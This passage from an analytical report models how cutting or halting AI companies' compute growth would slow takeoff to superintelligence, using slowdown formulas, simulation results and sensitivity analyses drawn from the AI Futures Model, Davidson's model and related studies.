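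| Rise in effective compute between the milestones | Takeoff time without the cut | Takeoff time with the cut | Overall slowdown | Slowdown at the last milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.6 months | 2.4 years | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 6.7 years | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 3 years | 18 years | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6 years | 36 years | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The recovery is almost complete once effective compute has risen tenfold, so N is close to the overall slowdown for most pairs of milestones. But the recovery is slow in calendar time. The company in the table takes more than two years to double its effective compute, and during that time its progress is on average nearly eight times slower than it would have been without the cut.

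A government that waits to cut compute until superintelligence is close therefore gets a larger slowdown factor, N, but a much shorter delay, because the delay is roughly N − 1 times the takeoff time that was left. The cut adds about two years if the company is one doubling away from superintelligence, and about 15 years if it is a thousandfold away.

### What the simulations found

To check the derivation, the modellers rebuilt the AI Futures Model around the new equation for effective compute, then cut compute in many simulations with random inputs. The median of about six and the interval from 3.5 to 8 come from these simulations. The modellers also found that the approximations in the derivation held fairly well.

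In simulations with every input at its median, N ranged from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable the AI was when the cut happened. The formula gives 5.4 with the median β of 0.315 and an ε of 0.65. The simulations include the slow early part of the recovery, which could explain why some of them give higher values.

The ends of the interval require different assumptions. The formula gives a slowdown of 3.5 when β is 0.315 and ε is 0.4. With ε at 0.65, N can't fall below 4.5 whatever β is, so the lowest simulated values are possible only if research depends less on compute. A slowdown of 8 with ε at 0.65 would require a β of about 2.6, which means that doubling software efficiency would make further progress six times slower for the same research effort. The simulated slowdowns vary mostly because of uncertainty about how fast software is improving today.

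The interval of 3.5 to 8 reflects only uncertainty about the inputs, because every simulation uses the same equations. It doesn't cover the possibility that a company switches to a kind of research that needs far less compute. Lifland considers this likely enough to adjust his own forecasts for it.

### Starting a model from scratch

The new equation treats all of a company's training as one continuous run that never ends. In practice companies sometimes start again from an untrained network, for example because a new design doesn't work with the old one. Their training runs also differ in length and may take up only part of the year.

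The modellers think this simplification favours the company with less compute, because in the model the company never loses the effective compute it has accumulated. A real company might have to build it up again at a tenth of the speed. The modellers therefore conclude that a real tenfold cut would probably slow takeoff somewhat more than it does in the model.

The extra slowdown from starting from scratch depends on when the company does it. Suppose that matching its best model from scratch would take a year with its old compute. Right after the cut, it would take ten years with the same software. Later in takeoff, the company's software is 1.7 times as efficient as it would have been at the same capability without the cut, so training takes only about six times as long, which is no worse than N. Starting from scratch therefore raises the slowdown factor mainly if the company has to do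 it early, though it adds years to the delay at any point.

Because restarting adds so many years, a company might keep an outdated design and lose whatever capabilities the new one would have made possible. The model also leaves this out.

### When the chips come back

The sixfold slowdown requires compute to stay at a tenth of its old level until takeoff ends. If the company could resume buying chips at its earlier pace, it would recover the lost compute in less than two years.

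A 2026 model of military strikes on data centres takes its equation for software progress from the AI Futures Model and estimates how long various attacks would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. In the model, destroying 50–90% of a country's AI compute had little effect, because each year brought more new chips than the year before. Attacking the factories that make the chips caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this worked well only early on, before the country had installed most of the chips it needed.

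The result also depends on who gets the surviving chips, because a country can lose most of its compute while its leading AI company loses very little. When the simulated government gave nine tenths of the surviving chips to the leading company, this almost cancelled out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories.

The scenario closest to the tenfold cut reduced the leading company's present and future compute by 90% and also attacked the supply chain. An early attack delayed superintelligence by about seven and a half years, but the delay shrank to six months as the attack moved closer to the date when the company would have finished training a superintelligence. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a cut multiplies the remaining takeoff time.

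### The same calculation in reverse

If less compute slows takeoff, more compute speeds it up. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses this argument to criticise Plan A, a deal between the United States and China proposed by the same group of forecasters. The two countries would pause software progress in about 2030, just before an intelligence explosion, but continue to build up compute. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

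By Forethought's reading, the group estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, 100 times the compute would make the explosion 5², or 25, times as fast. If it collapsed in 2040, 10,000 times the compute would make it 5⁴, or roughly 600, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken two years in 2030 would then take about a month in 2033 and little more than a day in 2040.

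The last figure extrapolates the formula a long way, because it assumes the elasticity stays the same while compute grows ten-thousandfold. Once AI does all the coding in the AI Futures Model, the overall exponent on compute is between 0.5 and 0.65. With β at 0.315, ten thousand times the compute would then speed up takeoff by a factor of 300 to 860. The factor of 600 is within that range, but a takeoff of about a day would leave no time for experiments and training runs that take weeks, however many chips the company has.

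A sudden increase in compute causes the opposite transition. If the extra chips went into training only when the deal collapsed, capability growth in 2033 would at first speed up by the full hundredfold, then fall back towards 25-fold as the company ran short of new software. The first part of the explosion would speed up the most, so the two governments would have the least time to react just after the deal broke down.

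## Calculating the effect of a halt in compute growth

When a halt in compute growth begins, an AI company has the same chips as the day before and makes progress at the same pace. The halt does more damage each year, as the company falls further behind the compute it would otherwise have bought. If that compute would have tripled every year, the company has a third of it after one year, a ninth after two and a twenty-seventh after three. A sudden cut in compute, by contrast, does the most damage at the start, and progress then partly recovers.

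The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a draft bill by the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026), proposes something close to a halt. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A ban on construction alone would be looser than the halts that modellers simulate, because companies could still put faster chips into existing data centres.

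### Two simulated halts

In 2026 one of the AI Futures modellers used the AI Futures Model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, to simulate a halt in the growth of training and experiment compute at two different dates.

| Compute stops growing | Automated Coder arrives | Time from that date to Automated Coder, without and with the halt | Time from Automated Coder to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | – | 1.33 years |
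| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 1.2 and 2.2 years | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | About 3 and 12 years | Well over 5 years |

The earlier halt delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, and the later one by only one. But the later halt also triples the time from Automated Coder to ASI, so ASI arrives in about 2035 instead of 2031. The modeller thinks this probably understates the effect, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, which a company that can't add chips would also lose.

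The default dates in these runs are out of date. AI Futures Project reported in its first quarterly update of 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would begin a year and a half before the Automated Coder arrives, and the delay would be much closer to one year than to nine.

### Why two years make such a difference

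If compute grows 2.5-fold a year on average, a company whose compute stops growing in 2029 has about six times as much as it had in 2027. It also has two more years of software improvements, and it keeps both gains after the halt. By then the Automated Coder is only 1.2 years away, and without the halt the company's compute would have grown about threefold in that time. A company whose compute stops growing in 2027 is about three years away from the Automated Coder, and without the halt its compute would have grown nearly 20-fold in that time.

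Training also continues after a halt, which reduces the halt's effect in the first year or two. Suppose a company's training compute has been tripling each year. One year after the halt, the total compute it has ever used for training is 2.1 times what it was at the halt, compared with three times if growth had continued. After three years the total has risen 4.3-fold instead of 27-fold, and after 12 years only 14-fold. The same amount of training each year adds a shrinking proportion to the total.

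Software progress also slows, because the company has to find harder improvements without the extra experiments that more compute would have allowed. A company close to its milestone reaches it before either effect becomes large, while a company far from its milestone makes the last part of its progress at the slowest pace.

The formula for the slowdown factor (N) gives a rough idea of what "well over 5 years" might mean. After an Automated Coder arrives, the company whose compute stopped growing in 2027 has about a sixth as much compute as the one whose compute stopped growing in 2029. With a compute elasticity (ε) of 0.65 and a difficulty exponent (β) of 0.315, this sixfold difference makes takeoff a little under four times as long, or about 15 years instead of four.

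Cutting compute tenfold as well as halting its growth would make the takeoff about six times as long as a halt alone. The company that stopped growing its compute in 2029 would take roughly 24 years instead of four if it also lost 90% of its compute when it reached the Automated Coder.

### Rebuilding the result by hand

The same modeller worked out on paper why the earlier halt makes progress about four times slower. The calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function as an approximation, and "research effort" here is already adjusted for duplicated work.

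1. In interviews and surveys of AI researchers, the modellers arrived at a gain of about 2.5 times in research effort from ten times the experiment compute. Since 10^0.40 is 2.5, the elasticity is 0.40.
2. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the modellers expect this to slow to about twofold by 2030. That growth multiplies research effort by 3^0.40, or 1.55, each year at first and by 2^0.40, or 1.3, later.
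3. A hundred times as many people writing code would only double research effort. The modeller raised this to three times to allow for extra researchers too, which gives an elasticity of 0.24. Human labour is growing about twofold a year, slowing to 1.5-fold, so it multiplies research effort by between 1.1 and 1.2 each year.
4. Typical values are 1.4 for compute and 1.15 for labour. Taking logarithms, compute accounts for 0.34 of a total of 0.48, or about 70% of the growth in research effort.

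When compute stops growing, research effort grows at 30% of its former rate. The law of motion implies that software progress slows by the same proportion, but only after a long time.

The growth rate of the pace of software progress equals the growth rate of research effort minus β times the pace. Before the halt, the two terms balance and the pace is steady. After it, effort grows too slowly to offset the rising difficulty, so the pace falls until the terms balance again. Measured against the default, the pace t years after the halt is

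0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × e^(−0.14t))

The 0.14 is 30% of the 0.48 from the fourth step. The difficulty exponent cancels out, provided software was on its steady path when the halt began.

| Years after the halt | Software progress relative to the default | Average since the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 55% | 72% |
| 5 | 46% | 63% |
| 12 | 34% | 49% |

Software therefore improves at about half its default speed from 2027 to 2039. If software and training compute each provided half of AI progress before the halt, the halt eliminates the contribution from training compute and halves the contribution from software. This leaves AI progress at a quarter of its original pace, in line with the simulated fourfold slowdown.

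### Where the approximation fails

The agreement is partly luck, because the company keeps training after its compute stops growing, and that training still contributes to progress. Total training compute rises 14-fold over 12 years, which is 3.8 doublings, compared with 19 if compute had continued to triple every year. Training therefore runs at 20% of its default pace and software at 49%. Averaging the two gives a slowdown of about three times instead of four.

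The 12-year period also comes from the simulation that the calculation is supposed to explain. For the later halt, the relevant period is 2.2 years, over which software averages 77% of its default pace and training 51%. This gives a slowdown by a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.8 in the simulation. The simple calculation therefore reproduces most of the difference between the two halt dates, even though it gets the longer delay wrong.

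The calculation also leaves out automation, which could change the result in either direction. AI coders add labour without more hiring, so less of the growth in research effort would depend on compute and the halt would matter less. But extra coders add less and less if the number of experiments can't grow. In the AI Futures Model, coding labour alone can raise research effort at most about 15-fold, a limit that a Cobb-Douglas function doesn't have. The modeller guessed that these errors roughly cancel out, but didn't calculate them separately.

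The calculation also assumes that hiring continues. If the company stopped adding staff as well, software progress after 12 years would fall to 15% of its default pace instead of 34%. A halt in hiring seems quite possible, because a company usually hires people and buys chips with the same investors' money.

Adding up the contributions of training and software relies on the older formula for effective compute, which counts past training as if it had used the newer software. The error is modest for a halt. If training compute and software efficiency had both been tripling every year before the halt, and software continued at that rate, effective compute after three years would be 116 times its starting level under the older formula and 53 times under the corrected one. The company would make up the difference with less than nine months of software progress.

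A more serious problem is the claim that software progress doesn't slow at all on the first day of the halt. This is true if compute contributes to software progress only through experiments. But some algorithms, such as the Transformer, become more valuable as training runs grow, and a company that stops scaling up immediately stops making those gains. For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) warns that limits on compute, from regulation or shortages of energy and chips, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

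*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while an AI company has enough training compute to use them. Once compute stops growing, capability soon stops growing too, however good the new algorithms are. This is probably too pessimistic for a real company, which could look instead for algorithms that make better use of the compute it has. Academic researchers already do this to some extent.

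### If software depends only on compute

Compute growth may slow without any government action. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result. Companies can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four or five. With these delays, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Growth showed little sign of slowing in 2026, when OpenAI's compute commitment roughly tripled.

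Whitfill and colleagues wanted to know what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizons. They used the usual law of motion but made experiment compute the only input to software research, with no labour from people or AI. If compute has been growing steadily for long enough, software efficiency grows r times as fast as experiment compute, where r is the returns to software research. Time horizons then follow

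growth rate of time horizon = γ × (growth rate of training compute + r × growth rate of experiment compute)

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% with software unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take r to be about 0.95 from earlier work. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows 0.45 × 1.95, or about 0.9, times as fast as compute, so halving compute growth also halves time horizon growth.

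This is proportional only if γ stays constant. The paper infers that γ is constant from OpenAI's record between 2018 and 2025, when time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates.

The forecast of a slowdown's effect uses OpenAI's spending projections, reported by the press in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that can complete a one-month task half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed, which is also why an early halt causes such long delays.

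Leaving out labour changes this forecast only slightly. When Whitfill and colleagues gave human labour two thirds of the weight in research and let OpenAI's staff grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The AI Futures hand calculation gives nearly the same answer. Halving compute growth would eventually slow research effort by 35% and training by 50%, so overall progress would slow by about 42%. The two approaches differ mainly on what happens once AI supplies most of the labour.

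If compute stopped growing, the underlying equations imply that software progress would continue but keep slowing, because a company with constant compute can still run experiments and find improvements. With the survey's elasticity of 0.40 and compute that had been tripling, software progress after 12 years would still be 16% as fast as before the halt. Proportionality, taken literally, instead implies that time horizons would stop growing when compute did.

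Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition because they expect software progress to adjust to a new rate of compute growth within months. But with an elasticity of 0.40, half of the adjustment would take nearly two years if compute had been tripling every year and its growth rate then halved. Their formula is therefore better suited to a slow change over a decade than to a sudden halt, and it probably overstates the effect of any slowdown in the first few years.

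### The test on two model families

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues needed models that differed in training compute but not in software. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes, and plotted time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales. If γ is constant, the points for each family should fall on a straight line, with the same slope for both families.

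A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. The lines flattened slightly at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every Llama model on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

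However, most of the time horizons in the test were estimates from other benchmarks, and the direct measurements of Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Some flattening also remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ decline as compute grows, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon increased from two years to seven, because each further gain in capability needed more compute.

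The test supports a stable link between training compute and time horizon when software is fixed. It also leaves untested the assumption that most people would dispute, which is about where better software comes from. The same straight lines could appear if researchers' ideas drove all software progress.

### What would prove the assumption wrong

A software intelligence explosion would most clearly refute the assumption, and Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts would fail from then on. A company could also refute the assumption earlier and less dramatically, if its software kept improving at the old rate for several years after its experiment compute stopped growing.

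DeepSeek-V3 looks like a case of this kind, since Epoch AI reports that export controls had limited the company's access to advanced chips. Its success shows that a company can do well with fewer chips than its competitors. But DeepSeek could build on published research, much of it from competitors with far more compute, and a halt would stop the growth of everyone's compute, including theirs.

Recent data on time horizons fit the theory less well. Whitfill and colleagues started from a doubling time of seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR's later figures show time horizons doubling about every three months since 2024. If the ratio between the growth rates of time horizons and compute were constant, compute growth would also have more than doubled. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute grew about 2.2-fold a year up to mid-2025, and even the tripling in 2026 amounts to only about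 40% more doublings per year.

The extra speed might come from AI doing more of the research, which the theory excludes. It might also come from new ways of training models to reason and carry out long tasks, which could raise time horizons quickly for a while without making research less dependent on compute. The forecast effect of a halt depends on which explanation is right, because AI labour would continue to grow with better software after compute stopped growing, but a one-time gain from a new training method would run out.

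## Testing how far the answer depends on the assumptions

The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute depends mainly on two rough estimates, the compute elasticity (ε) and the difficulty exponent (β). The formula for the slowdown factor (N) is simple enough that readers can calculate by hand how much an error in either estimate would change N.

### Changing one input at a time

For a cut of size f, the formula is equivalent to

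N = f ÷ f^((1 − ε)/(1 + β))

If a company had its chips cut by a factor of f and couldn't make up for any of the loss, takeoff would be f times as long. Having better software at each level of capability makes up for part of the loss, so f is divided by the amount recovered. With ε at 0.65 and β at 0.5, the divisor for a tenfold cut is 1.7, which gives the earlier result that takeoff is 5.8 times as long.

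Taking the natural logarithm of N and differentiating shows how sensitive it is to each input. The logarithm rises by

- ln f / (1 + β) per unit of ε
- ln f × (1 − ε) / (1 + β)² per unit of β.

With the same values, these slopes are 1.54 and 0.36. Raising ε by 0.1 makes N about 17% larger, while raising β by 0.1 makes it about 3% larger. An error in ε always changes N more than an equal error in β, by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − ε). That factor is 4.3 here, and 2.5 if ε is 0.4.

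β matters most when ε is low. Research then slows much less than training, so the company can build up a lot of extra software, and β determines how hard that software is to find. If ε were one, research would slow as much as training and β would make no difference. If β is very high, neither input matters much, because N is already close to f.

Errors in ε also matter more for bigger cuts in compute. With β at 0.5, raising ε by 0.1 increases N by 5% if a company loses half its compute and by 36% if it loses 99%.

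N changes less per unit of β than per unit of ε, but β is uncertain over a wider range, so the two uncertainties can change N by similar amounts. Raising ε from 0.4 to 0.65 increases N by about 55% when β is 0.315. Raising β from 0.2 to 1 increases N by 58% when ε is 0.4 and by 31% when ε is 0.65.

### From measured software progress to β

Modellers can't observe β directly, but they can calculate it from growth rates if software is on its steady path:

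β = growth rate of research effort ÷ growth rate of software efficiency

Research effort here is already adjusted for duplicated work, and the growth rates are natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. If software improved faster than a modeller thought, with the same growth in effort, then the difficulty of finding improvements must be rising more slowly than the modeller thought. Both β and N are then lower.

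Suppose research effort grows 1.6-fold a year, about the same as in the hand calculation for a halt. The natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47. If software improves tenfold a year, β is 0.47/2.30, or 0.20. If it improves threefold, β is 0.47/1.10, or 0.43. The table covers Epoch AI's whole interval for software progress, from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

| Yearly software progress | β | N with ε = 0.65 | N with ε = 0.4 |
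|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.68 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 0.43 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | 0.20 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 50-fold | 0.12 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

In the AI Futures modellers' simulations, uncertainty about the rate of software progress affects N more than uncertainty about today's compute elasticity, the other important input. Software progress also matters more here if ε is between 0.6 and 0.65 during takeoff. With β at 0.315, that range of ε changes N only from 5.0 to 5.4, while the table's interval for software progress changes it from 4.9 to 6.2. The choice between the table's last two columns has a larger effect than the choice between threefold and tenfold progress, but that comparison relies on an ε of 0.4, which applies only before AI takes over the coding.

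Growth in research effort also affects β, but it is less uncertain than software progress. The hand calculation implies growth of between about 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold a year, and this range changes β by a factor of 1.7. The interval for software progress changes β by a factor of 5.6.

The illustration explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With ε at 0.65, N would reach eight, the top of the simulated interval, if software improved only 1.2-fold a year. The simulations vary many other inputs at the same time and include the slow early part of the recovery.

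The rate of software progress has a much larger effect on the delay in years. Suppose ASI requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute and, without the cut, a company with frozen compute would make progress at a steady rate. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last three years, and if it grew threefold a year, takeoff would last 6.3. With ε at 0.65, the cut would add about 12 years at the faster rate and 29 at the slower one. A disagreement that changes N by about a tenth can therefore more than double the delay.

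All of this assumes that software is on its steady path, but Stockfish wasn't. Its growth ratio was almost three times the better estimate of r, so calculating β from growth rates would have given a value almost three times too low. If the same were true of AI software improving tenfold a year, β would be about 0.6 instead of 0.2, and N would be 6.0 instead of 5.1.

### The same answer from different inputs

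Many combinations of inputs give a sixfold slowdown. For a tenfold cut, N is six whenever β is about 3.5 − 4.5 × ε, such as when ε is 0.65 and β is 0.58, or when ε is 0.4 and β is 1.7.

If research effort grows 1.6-fold a year, the combination with a β of 0.58 implies that software improves 2.3-fold a year, while the one with a β of 1.7 implies only 1.3-fold, the cautious rate that Davidson assumed in 2023. Both combinations give the same N for a compute cut of any size if all uses of compute shrink equally, but they give different values if a government restricts only one use.

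| Tenfold cut in | N with ε = 0.65, β = 0.58 | N with ε = 0.4, β = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Research compute only | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Both | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If β is 1.7, limiting training runs achieves most of the slowdown, as long as the company can't move the spare chips to research. If β is 0.58, restricting research compute achieves slightly more than restricting training. A modeller who used the wrong β could therefore get the headline result right and still give a government bad advice about what to restrict.

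Agreement between forecasters can be misleading for the same reason. One commentator guessed that, once AI does all the research, cutting a company's compute to a fifth would make its algorithmic progress about 3.5 times slower. If the elasticity is constant, a tenfold cut would slow progress sixfold, the same as the AI Futures result. But the guess covers only research, so it implies an ε of 0.78, above the AI Futures Model's maximum. Including the slower training would raise N to nearly seven.

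### Changing every input at once

Modellers call repeated simulation with random inputs the Monte Carlo method. The spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty. To find out where it comes from, a modeller can calculate how much of the variance, a standard measure of spread, would disappear if one input were known exactly:

share of variance = 1 − average variance left after learning the input ÷ original variance

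In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli tests how far the occurrence of a software intelligence explosion depends on the assumptions. He scores each run as one if an explosion occurs and zero if it doesn't. Since 49% of the runs score one, the variance is 0.49 × 0.51, or 0.25. In the fifth of the runs with the slowest efficiency progress, no explosions occur, so the variance is zero. In the fifth with the fastest progress, explosions occur in 85% of the runs, and the variance is about 0.13.

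| What the modeller learns exactly | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency | 45% |
| Growth in research inputs | 11% |
| How task lengths are distributed | 2% |
| How easily tasks replace one another | 2% |
| Software's share of time horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth in time horizons | 0% |
| Everything except growth in AI efficiency | 24% |

The 45% and 24% add up to only 69%. The remaining 31% disappears only if a modeller learns efficiency growth together with other inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 log points a year is enough for an explosion if research inputs grow by 0.8, but not if they grow by 1.0. A modeller who changes one input at a time would miss this interaction.

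An input can be poorly known and still have a small share. The estimate of how task lengths are distributed is one of the weakest in the model, but it rarely changes the outcome, because capability usually improves fast enough for an explosion anyway. The shares also depend on the range assumed for each input. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli averages the error margins of four sources but leaves out the disagreement between them. So 95% of his draws lie between 0.42 and 2.02 log points a year, although one source gives 0.09. A wider range would probably raise efficiency growth's share above 45%.

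These shares don't apply to N, because the strength of the feedback loop cancels out of the slowdown formula. Better measurements of software progress would still help with both questions. The relevant measurement for N is how efficiently companies train models, while for Tadepalli's question it is mostly how efficiently they run them.

### What drives the results in Davidson's model

In Davidson's 2023 simulations for Open Philanthropy, takeoff time ranges from 0.3 years at the 1st percentile to 28 years at the 99th. It depends strongly on how much compute is needed to train human-level AI. If little is needed, the gap between the milestones can't be very large, and the company can also cross it faster.

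Takeoff is faster if human-level AI is easy to train, because it then starts while the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, and developers can increase that share using chips that already exist. In Davidson's rough calculation without AI automation, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross, but a gap of two takes only two or three years, because the growing share of chips covers one of those two orders of magnitude. Most takeoffs of under a year either combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase this share or start when AI has already automated much of AI research.

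Davidson also found "massive uncertainty" in the historical data on software. Most measurements in specific fields showed efficiency doubling every one to two years, faster than he assumed. He estimated that a less cautious assumption would bring human-level AI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

No breakdown of variance for Davidson's model is as detailed as Tadepalli's. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, written by the developers who programmed the model, presents 10,000 simulations and an analysis of which parameters matter, but calls that analysis "superficial".

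Most of the factors that determine takeoff time in Davidson's model have little effect on N. The company with the compute cut and the company without it have to cross the same gap, so the size of the gap affects N only through the early recovery. The calculation holds both companies' compute fixed, so neither can take a larger share of the world's chips.

### Errors that sampling can't reveal

Even a very large simulation tests only the equations the modeller put into it. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the choice of equation determines much of the result in takeoff models.

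Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity can't occur under the usual equation. A simulation that samples only that equation's exponents will therefore never produce it, however wide the ranges. Ord argues that the probability of such growth is no longer negligible once a modeller gives some probability to other equations.

A different equation could also change N considerably. If the pace of research rose with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it, the compute elasticity would shrink as a company grew. In suitable units, cutting effort from 100 to 10 would halve the pace, but cutting it from a million to 100,000 would reduce it by only a sixth. A participant in the debate about compute bottlenecks considered a similar equation but didn't find it convincing. In other sciences, it would imply that increasing research beyond some point is useless,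 which has never happened.

Inputs can also be correlated. In Davidson's model, linking training requirements to the gap reduces the median gap from 4 to about 3.3 orders of magnitude and shortens takeoff from about five years to four. Tadepalli draws his inputs independently because they come from unrelated sources. Treating measurement errors as independent is reasonable, but the sources also cover different periods. He divides efficiency growth measured mainly between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth since late 2022.

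In the slowdown formula, ε and β are linked. Compute has been growing quickly, so if today's ε is higher than modellers think, research effort has also been growing faster than they think, and β must be higher too. If today's ε were 0.65 instead of 0.4, effort in the illustration would have grown twofold a year instead of 1.6-fold. With tenfold software progress, β would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. N would then be 5.4, whereas changing ε alone gives 5.1.

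The formula also assumes that ε stays constant over a tenfold change in compute. This is nearly true in the AI Futures Model, where compute and labour are only weak complements, but it could be badly wrong if they are strong ones. With equal weights on compute and labour, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 found in manufacturing, ten times the experiment compute would increase research effort 2.4-fold, while a tenth would reduce it 4.2-fold. The AI Futures estimate of ε comes from asking researchers about the gain from ten times more compute. If they answered correctly but σ were 0.7, a modeller who used their answer to estimate the effect of a tenfold cut would get an N of about 3.4 instead of 5.1, with β at 0.315.

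Finally, the models extrapolate far beyond the growth rates that economists have observed. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have tested the underlying equations on growth of a few per cent a year. At 3% a year, technology takes 23 years to double, whereas the first doubling after full automation takes 11 days in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Chan and colleagues expect the equations to break down with enormous amounts of research labour, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

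Correcting an error of this kind would lengthen the faster company's takeoff by the larger proportion and so make N smaller. Suppose a model gives a takeoff of one year without a cut and six years with it, but leaves out six months of steps that take the same time however much compute a company has. The true times are 1.5 and 6.5 years, so N is about 4.3 instead of six. If the model instead gave two months without the cut and one year with it, adding the same six months to both would reduce N from six to 2.25.
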